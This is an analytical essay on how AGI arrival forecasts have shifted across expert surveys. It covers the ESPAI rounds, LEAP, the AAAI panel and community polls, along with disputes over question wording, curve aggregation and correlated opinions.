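Yudkowsky openly doubted this approach. In a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, he made fun of people outside AI who presented neural networks as revolutionary when, he wrote, three decades of work on them had produced no general intelligence. Elsewhere he called himself "no fan of neurons". His main objection was to arguing from resemblance. A network may be parallel and interconnected like a human brain, but so is an earthworm's brain, and he saw no law that a machine sharing one property with the brain must share the others. He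 suggested that the brain's abilities might come entirely from the long selection that shaped it rather than from its being made of neurons.

He also objected to neural networks because they were opaque, regardless of whether they would work. In a 2008 book chapter, he granted that they had "grown in power" over the decades but complained that their users had no idea how the networks reached their decisions. He wanted an AI whose goals would provably stay the same while it rewrote itself, and he thought opaque methods were unsuited to this.

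After large language models (the networks behind chatbots) succeeded, LessWrong members went back to Yudkowsky's 2007 post and argued about how to read it. One member said Yudkowsky had been wrong. Another replied that the networks of 2007 hadn't produced the later successes, which also needed better designs and much faster computers. This member read the post as a criticism of people who treated "neural networks" as a slogan, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised a robot that ran on a network of about twenty artificial neurons. The first member answered that this example supported the opposite conclusion, because the robot's builders knew what each neuron did, which showed that Yudkowsky was excited about designs that people understood in detail.

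The defender also suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the promise of neural networks because he thought them dangerous. The critic objected that a person with that worry could have said nothing, or published a coded version of the prediction to reveal later. The defender eventually agreed that the posts counted against Yudkowsky's judgment of which research would work, though not necessarily against his judgment of which research would be safe.

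That seems a fair reading of the posts. He probably wouldn't have written about neural networks this way if he had expected them to lead to AGI, though the posts don't show that he thought they never could.

The disagreement mattered for timelines because only one of the views gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate. If networks gain human-like abilities when they reach roughly the size of a brain, a forecaster can use the rate at which computers are improving to estimate when such a network will be affordable. One participant in the later dispute thought this common view had aged well, and recalled that people who reasoned this way had mostly given dates in the 2020s or 2030s. If AGI has to wait until somebody understands intelligence, that insight could come in ten years or in a hundred, and faster computers might not bring it much closer. Yudkowsky continued to distrust brain comparisons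 and later criticized Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast on those grounds.

### From single years to probability curves

In a 2020 LessWrong thread, some members posted probability curves for when AGI would arrive, a much fuller forecast than a single year. The thread is less useful as a measure of what members in general believed, because those most likely to post a curve had already worked out a forecast and were willing to defend it in public.

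Individual forecasts were influential in the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, published one in August 2021. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists his estimates as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who worked on AI risk would have known these figures, so any later poll of the community partly measures the views of people who had already seen his forecast.

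Polls on the Effective Altruism Forum itself are harder to use. In *Quick polls on AI timelines*, participants forecast, among other things, the "Year of Crazy", the year by which at least one of several drastic events would have happened. The forum's polling software displayed one participant's forecast as "70% 2026" when they meant 2029. Another user recommended writing out predictions in words so that readers could understand them.

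### AI safety leaders in 2026

A more careful poll took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to make theirs public. The organizers defined AGI as AI that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy", doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. As in the ESPAI, the AI only had to be capable of doing these jobs, not actually be used for them.

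The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. An optional second question asked when the chance would reach 25%, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included physical jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer.

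The median in the 2026 survey is 47 years earlier than in LessWrong's 2011 survey, and the middle half of the answers spans five years instead of a hundred. But the 2011 survey was open to anyone who read the website, while the 2026 survey went to people the organizers had invited to a meeting because of their work on existential risk. As one commenter on the results pointed out, someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of AI safety and is unlikely to be at such a meeting.

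Another commenter objected that even among people concerned with existential risk, the organizers had drawn mostly from one circle, which the commenter thought accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The circle's central members had written the memos that attendees read beforehand, and the commenter worried that polling the attendees afterward created an echo chamber. An organizer agreed that there was some effect but thought it was small, because many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. This complaint was mostly about the questions on priorities, and for timelines the invitation list seems the more serious problem.

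Critics also said the survey made the future look more certain than it is. One cited January 2026 forecasts by members of the AI Futures Project for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, a gap of 168 years. His colleague Eli Lifland's gap was 137 years. Both ranges are much wider than 2027 to 2045.

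Another commenter pointed out that these are different kinds of range. Kokotajlo's 168 years measure one person's uncertainty, while the survey's 18 years measure the spread between the medians of 59 people. Respondents could all give a median of 2033 and still each think that AGI might take until 2150. The organizers asked only for the 25% and 50% years, so the results don't show how much probability respondents gave to very late dates. It is therefore a misreading to quote 2027 to 2045 as the period in which AI safety leaders expect AGI.

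The first critic then made a better comparison, between the medians in this survey and those of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 ESPAI. The middle half of the researchers' medians for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The critic attributed the gap mostly to asking different people, since the surveys were only a little over two years apart. Someone else pointed to the definition, because automating 90% of jobs is a more practical target than automating all of them. Both probably contributed, since a similar change of threshold doubled the median wait in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

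## What have larger surveys of AI researchers found since 2016?

Müller and Bostrom's survey reached only 55 mainstream AI researchers. In 2016, 352 researchers answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and 2,778 answered the 2023 round. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organizers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they are interested in human-level AI. The series is therefore the best record of what working researchers expected, although most people invited never reply.

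### How the survey works

For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. These are two of the main meetings on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Between early May and late June, 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, because researchers with strong views about human-level AI might have been more likely to take part. The survey took about twelve minutes, and the organizers offered payment for completing it.

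Most respondents forecast HLMI, which covers every task, and a smaller number forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Some received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, while others received the years (10, 25 and 50 years ahead) and filled in the probabilities. The two versions produce different forecasts, so the organizers give them equal weight when they calculate the HLMI date.

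Grace and colleagues checked whether their respondents were unusual by comparing public information about them with public information about a random sample of 399 researchers who hadn't replied. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. This is better evidence than Müller and Bostrom got from the three non-respondents who answered their follow-up emails, but it doesn't show whether the groups were equally excited about AI. Grace and colleagues accept that the groups could differ in ways they didn't measure.

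### The 2016 results

The combined forecast in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). It gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138). The puzzling gap between the two questions was therefore present from the first round, with the 50% dates 77 years apart.

Grace and colleagues had surveyed only authors at two machine-learning conferences, so they compared their result with a survey Toby Walsh published in 2017, which put an almost identical question to a broader range of specialists. Walsh's AI experts gave a median year of 2061 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and his roboticists gave 2065, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers. (The 2057 figure is presumably the median of the individual answers, since the combined curve reached 50% in 2061.) Specialists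 in different parts of the field apparently had similar expectations.

Where respondents had grown up mattered much more. Grace and colleagues grouped people by the region where they had studied as undergraduates, a rough substitute for country of origin. The combined forecast of those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The two largest national groups differed by a similar amount, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the Asian respondents were working or studying outside Asia by then, so their current laboratories can't fully explain the difference. Seniority and number of citations didn't predict a respondent's date.

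The regional groups disagreed less about the near future. Asian and North American respondents both expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in a little over ten years. The North Americans' date for surgeons was about ten years later than the Asians', and their date for the full automation of labor was 64 years later.

When they gave these dates, two thirds of the respondents already thought that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% thought the opposite. Their median career was six years long, so they were mostly comparing the early 2010s with the middle of that decade. However, they didn't expect HLMI to set off a sudden leap. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI.

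### Six years with little change

Baobao Zhang, one of the organizers of the 2016 survey, ran another with colleagues in late 2019, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. Researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060 of "human-level machine intelligence", which required machines to do every or almost every task that people could do at the time. "Almost every" makes this target somewhat easier than the ESPAI's HLMI, so it should come sooner, but the date was only one year earlier than in 2016. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again, which no ESPAI round had done.

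The second ESPAI took place in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organizers again invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people responded, about 17% of those contacted. In the results AI Impacts first published, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059.

The 50% date for FAOL moved 26 years later, from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, while the HLMI date moved one or two years earlier. This probably does not mean that researchers had lost confidence. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would make people slightly more optimistic about machines doing every task but much more pessimistic about machines doing every job. Fewer people answer the FAOL question, and for an event more than a century away, a small change in the probabilities can shift the date by decades.

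The 10% date for HLMI also moved later, from 2025 to 2029. This may largely reflect the passage of time rather than growing caution. Six years had gone by without HLMI, and even a forecaster who had learned nothing new would have had to rule them out. Ruling out those years would also push the 50% date a few years later. Since that date stayed where it was, researchers may have become a little more optimistic, though much less so than a year later.

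### The 2023 round: twelve years or thirteen?

The third ESPAI had 2,778 respondents, nearly four times as many as the second, after the organizers extended the invitation from two venues to six: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. All the respondents had published in at least one of these venues in the previous year. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey took place in October 2023, and almost all of its questions were identical to those in the earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues report that adding the new venues had no notable effect on opinion.

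The HLMI forecast comes from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast from another 774. Together, the first group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continued "without major negative disruption". The second group gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date for FAOL was 48 years earlier than in 2022.

Grace and colleagues describe the new HLMI date, 2047, as thirteen years earlier than the old one. The 2022 results gave 2059, only twelve years later than 2047, but reprocessing the 2022 answers moved that date to 2060. The comparison should use the corrected date, because otherwise part of the difference between the surveys would come from how the organizers handled the data. The thirteen-year shift has since become a standard figure, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting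 methods, gives it as the main finding of this series.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved far less. The survey asked when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 32 of these questions had also appeared in 2022. The 50% dates became earlier for 21 tasks and later for the other 11. On average, they moved one year earlier.

An expectation of faster progress could partly explain why the HLMI forecast moved by thirteen years while the task forecasts moved by only one year on average. If a forecaster decided that progress would be about one and a half times as fast as they had thought, then, measured from 2022, HLMI would be 25 years away instead of 38, and a task that had been six years away would be four years away. This can't be the whole explanation, because the task would still move by two years, more than the one-year average. Respondents seem to have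 changed their general picture of the future more than their view of any particular task.

Respondents in the FAOL group first had to suggest an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The largest number of suggestions, 91, were computer and mathematical occupations, followed by 77 in the natural and social sciences and 56 in health care. Computer scientists may have good reasons to expect their own field to be among the last automated, but they may also just know more about the difficulties of their own work than about those of other jobs. FAOL requires machines to be capable of every job, so it can't arrive before they can do the hardest job a respondent has in mind.

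Respondents also estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had been available. They thought progress would have slowed the most if the fall in computing costs had been halved, and the least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues take the results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. That would weaken forecasts that calculate a date from the growth of computing alone. However, a surprising number of respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and some of them may have misunderstood the question.

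The regional difference was still there in 2023, though it seems to have shrunk. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than all other respondents. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 44-year gap in 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. In October 2025, Grace was still describing them as "coming soon" in the AI Impacts FAQ. The results were nearly two years old when they came out, a long delay in a field where the previous survey had found a thirteen-year shift within one year.

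AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a survey with more respondents than those of 2016 or 2022, but far fewer than that of 2023. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expected arrival dates had moved earlier again.

The forecasts did not move earlier on every question. In the survey released in September 2026, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The comparable forecast in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. A four-year difference on one question is small and could easily be noise, but it gives no sign that researchers had become more optimistic about mathematics. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved a Millennium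 Prize problem the same month the survey was released, though formal validation could take several years.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

In March 2025 a panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society for the field, published a report on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, and 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this result as evidence that experts think AGI is far away.

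The question was about a method, though, and didn't mention a date. Someone among the 76% could believe that current approaches lack an essential ingredient but that researchers will find it within five years, and so have a short timeline. Someone in the minority might have a very long timeline because they think scaling would eventually work but the money or electricity will run out first.

The 76% figure is the share of respondents who chose one of two answers, so it doesn't show how unlikely they thought success was. Someone who gives scaling a 40% chance of success can honestly call it unlikely. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, because developers regularly change how they train and use their models. If AGI arrived after a dozen such changes, people could disagree about whether scaling had produced it.

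The AAAI result is therefore compatible with the ESPAI forecasts. A researcher whose median year for HLMI is 2047 has allowed more than two decades for new ideas and may well doubt that the methods of 2025 would be enough. The AAAI survey is evidence that many researchers did not share the confidence in scaling common at the leading AI companies, but it cannot be used to estimate when HLMI will arrive.

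### LEAP's question about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The ESPAI draws a new sample of authors for each round, while LEAP puts new questions to the same panel every month. LEAP's experts are also more varied. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so LEAP's experts are not interchangeable with the ESPAI's. Fifty-eight superforecasters also answered the same questions.

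The panel made its AGI forecasts in its eighth survey wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, and then the year in which they expected this to happen if it did. This gives the question a clear way to be settled, which most questions about AGI lack. It could also make the dates later than forecasts of the system's actual arrival, because a system might meet both conditions for some time before a majority of the panel was convinced.

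A footnote to the results words the definition differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. Panelists presumably based their answers on the two conditions in the main text, which are more precise.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognize AGI before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

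News reports tend to shorten such a result to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which makes it sound earlier than it is. If one person held all of the experts' median views, the chance of recognized AGI would be 25% of 80%, or 20%, by 2039. It would be 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. (The calculation is only approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.)

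The result is surprisingly late compared with the 2023 ESPAI. Even the panelists' conditional date was three years later than the ESPAI's 2047, although they had two and a half more years of progress to go on and LEAP's AGI is in most respects an easier target than HLMI, which must also do physical work and be cheaper than people. The need for a majority of the panel to agree may account for some of the difference. The different mix of people and the method of combining answers probably matter too. LEAP reports the median answer, while the ESPAI averages everyone's curves, which lets a minority with very early dates make the combined date earlier.

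LEAP experts who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Movement and disagreement

The table compares the surveys that asked for dates.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences (21% of those contacted) | HLMI | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
| | | FAOL | 10% by 2036, 50% by 2138 |
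| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | AI researchers, including some from the 2016 survey | Every or almost every human task | 50% by 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences (17%) | HLMI | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060 (first published as 2059) |
| | | FAOL | 50% by 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15%) | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| | | FAOL | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
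| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts, fewer than a quarter of them computer scientists | AGI (non-physical work), recognized by most panelists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| | Superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

In the three surveys from 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for human-level AI was 2061, 2060 and 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, thirteen years earlier. A steady revision of views as AI improved would have produced a more gradual change. Either something changed many researchers' minds between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, or the two groups of respondents differed in a way the organizers didn't detect.

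The individual forecasts behind these dates varied widely in every round. In the published chart of the 2023 results, the uncertainty band around the combined HLMI curve is narrower than in 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that the band shows how precisely the survey measured the average view. It narrowed because more researchers responded, and their forecasts had not converged.

Even the average forecast depends on which answers are included. Adamczewski pooled the 2023 HLMI and FAOL forecasts, treating them as two attempts to date the same event, and the combined curve reached 50% in 2073. That is 26 years later than the date usually quoted from the survey, 2047, and the difference is twice the 13-year shift that made the survey famous.

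## How much of the shift was a real change of mind?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates" from mid-century in Müller and Bostrom's poll to 2061 in the 2016 ESPAI and 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI. But the first of these changes, from mid-century to 2061, was toward a later date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) looked at 19 surveys going back to 1972 and concluded that forecasts had moved later since 2016, with most falling between 2040 and 2070.

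The forecast date could have moved from mid-century to 2061 without anyone changing their mind, because the ESPAI used a stricter definition of HLMI and surveyed a different group of people. The move to 2047 is harder to explain without a change of mind, because AI Impacts asked similar researchers nearly the same questions. It could still come from a different mix of respondents, from the wording or the calculation, or from researchers repeating what they had heard from one another.

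### The same people, asked again

The most direct test is to ask the same people again. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to complete answers from 2016. These 49 people saw the same definition of HLMI both times. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second.

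With so few people, a 14-year shift is not statistically significant, and part of it may reflect the three years that had passed without HLMI. The result is too weak to show that researchers had come to expect HLMI later, but it counts against the idea that they were moving toward earlier dates before 2019.

The new respondents in 2019 also did not expect human-level AI sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents when Zhang and colleagues recalculated those answers with the same method, even though the target in the 2019 question was easier.

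Yet the 2019 respondents did notice progress. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language processing may be the reason. Researchers apparently moved their forecast for writing 25 years earlier without moving their forecast for HLMI any earlier. In 2023, by contrast, the HLMI forecast moved thirteen years earlier and the average task forecast only one. Respondents don't seem to base their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for particular tasks.

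The ESPAI date moved around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but nobody has published answers from the same people before and after it. The evidence on whether the mix of respondents changed is therefore indirect, but fairly good. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had published only at the four added venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about a quarter of a year for HLMI and about six years for FAOL, so adding venues can't account for the shifts of 13 years in HLMI and 48 years in FAOL.

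A change in where respondents came from can't easily explain the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) eleven years earlier than everyone else. Even if their share of respondents had risen from zero in 2022 to 100% in 2023, this gap would have moved the forecast by only about eleven years, and the real change in the mix must have been far smaller. Citations and time in the field had no significant effect on the forecasts.

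The remaining possibility is that ChatGPT made researchers with strong views about AI's future more willing to take the survey. But only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so there weren't many such researchers to shift the average.

More recent matched answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists judged how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Each panelist assigned a probability to each level, which gives an average expected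 level.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Among the experts who answered both times, the share whose first choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

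The shift in LEAP's forecasts is a real change of mind, because the same experts answered the same question. The shift was modest, with three large downward revisions for every four large upward ones. The question was about AI's impact by a fixed year, so the answers don't show how many years earlier the experts now expect AGI. LEAP has asked about AGI's arrival only once.

### Every task or every job

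The 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation of labor (2116) can't be explained by differences between the people who answered each question, because AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two questions at random. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey, so it isn't a fluke of one survey.

Apart from the words "task" and "occupation", Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for a job they expected to be among the last automated.

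The assumption about disruption is probably too weak to explain the gap. The HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. If respondents privately saw some chance of a disaster that would stop HLMI for good, they would have to put that chance at 37.5% to bring their overall chance of HLMI by 2110 down to 50% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Even then, the 50% date would be 2110, still earlier than 2116. Thinking through a list of occupations that are hard to automate seems a likelier cause, though nobody has tested this by asking the HLMI question after the same list.

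Neither the HLMI date nor the FAOL date is obviously the right one. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive before AI can do each one. Yet the 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem by about 2050, three years after their date for HLMI. But the survey also included a version of Hanson's question about past progress in each subfield. If progress continued at the pace implied by the median answer, it would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. Grace and colleagues warn that no particular share of subfields has to reach human level before AI in general does.

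When other researchers quote these dates, they mostly give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and the other 13 gave neither. Someone who knows the survey only through citations will think that AI researchers expect full automation much sooner than their answers as a whole suggest.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

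The wording of the HLMI question itself also affected the answers. Some respondents were asked for years and others for probabilities, and the median answers in 2023 were as follows.

| What the respondent received | Median answers for HLMI |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Periods of 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

The median respondent said 20 years when asked how long it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%. Respondents asked instead for the chance within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The combined curves show the same doubling, with HLMI 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar in 2019, when people who supplied years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who supplied probabilities.

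The wording doesn't always affect the answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports on a survey that used both wordings to ask AI researchers and the public when an AI would have subjective experience. It found no significant difference between the two wordings.

A person with a settled forecast would give matching answers to both wordings of the question. Many researchers seem to have a rough sense that HLMI is a few decades off and give a number when asked. Adamczewski notes in passing that expert opinion on the question could be called undefined or unstable. The published date of 2047 combines a date around 2040 from one wording with a date around 2057 from the other, and it would move if AI Impacts changed the balance of the two wordings.

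Every round split respondents equally between the two question wordings, so the wording can't have produced the change between rounds. Grace and colleagues checked for a change among the people who supplied years. With the most extreme answers trimmed off, their average wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), although about one of those years had passed between the surveys. Their average wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) fell by 37.5 years (13 to 62). Even the people who supplied probabilities in 2023, the half that gave longer waits, gave a shorter wait than the two halves combined had given in 2022.

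### From the answers to a headline year

Adamczewski's reanalysis asks how much of the 2023 result comes from the way AI Impacts fits and combines the individual curves.

Fitting a curve can badly distort an individual's view. One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would arrive within 150 years, but the gamma curve that AI Impacts fitted to this person's answers gave 99.98%. This happens because the method treats a miss of a few percentage points as equally serious everywhere on the curve, although near 0% or 100% a few points can separate "probably" from "certainly". Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, but most fits were acceptable, which may be why his more flexible curves barely changed the group result.

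How the curves are combined matters more. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose three people give HLMI a 2%, 5% and 80% chance of arriving by some early year. The average is 29%, but the median is 5%. If they give 20%, 95% and 100% for a much later year, the average is about 72% and the median is 95%. The average curve therefore rises early and then flattens, because a few people with unusual views raise it in early years and lower it in later ones. The median curve is steeper and makes the group look more certain than its members are as a whole. Adamczewski has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement.

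For both questions, the two methods differ mostly in the early and late parts of the curve. Adamczewski found that his settings gave 50% dates very similar to the published ones when he kept HLMI and FAOL separate. His much later headline year of 2073 therefore comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions.

Whether to pool the answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is a matter of judgment. The case for pooling is that the two should arrive at about the same time, so a reader who sees only the HLMI date of 2047 gets half of the evidence. The case against is that the pooled date is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and few respondents may hold it. On the FAOL question, Adamczewski found two large clusters of people, one that gave almost no chance of full automation by 2100 and one that was almost certain of it.

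None of this could have created the shift between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts processed both surveys in the same way. But a change of method between surveys could easily produce a false shift. When Zhang and colleagues used their own method to recalculate the date from the 2016 survey, the same answers gave 2058 instead of 2061.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In November 2025 the institute published what seemed to be a probability for this scenario, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of it.

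Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists couldn't choose "none of these". Bouchard argued that including so much progress in the lowest option might raise people's expectations.

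Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so anyone expecting less progress could choose the slow one. Some people had even told the institute that the slow scenario had already come true. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the list influenced the answers. To find out, the institute would have to give some panelists a different list and compare their answers with the others'. Murphy said that LEAP was running tests of framing, with results to follow.

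Bouchard later questioned what the 23% measured. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so their answers were forecasts of vote shares. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, despite giving "rapid" almost no chance of winning. An expert who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expected nobody to, could give the same answer.

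Murphy at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities, with a note that they referred to the best match. After a forum user called titotal also raised the issue, the institute changed the report. By December 2, 2025, the institute was describing the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, and it matters for measuring opinion over time, because anyone who compared the original 23% with a later, actual probability would find a change of opinion that no panelist had made.

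### How many opinions are there?

Even if thousands of researchers did change their minds, their answers may contain much less evidence than thousands of independent answers would. Averaging cancels out errors when some people guess too early and others too late, but not an error that everyone shares.

Suppose that each of *n* forecasters has an error with variance *s*², and that the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* fully independent forecasters, it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

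*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With the 2,778 respondents of 2023 and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 2,778 ÷ 834.1, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many people answer a survey, the effective number of independent respondents never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between respondents. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten respondents are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and adding the next 2,768 raises that only to about 3.3.

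The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody can measure it until HLMI arrives and the errors become known. But it is probably not close to zero. Even if researchers don't copy each other's forecasts, they read the same papers, try the same products and answer the same oddly worded questions. If ChatGPT persuaded 2,000 researchers to choose earlier dates, all 2,000 changed their minds, but largely because of one piece of evidence.

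### Who defers to whom?

A survey of two online communities provides direct evidence of copying. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 Bio Anchors report. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke counts Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions and arguments.

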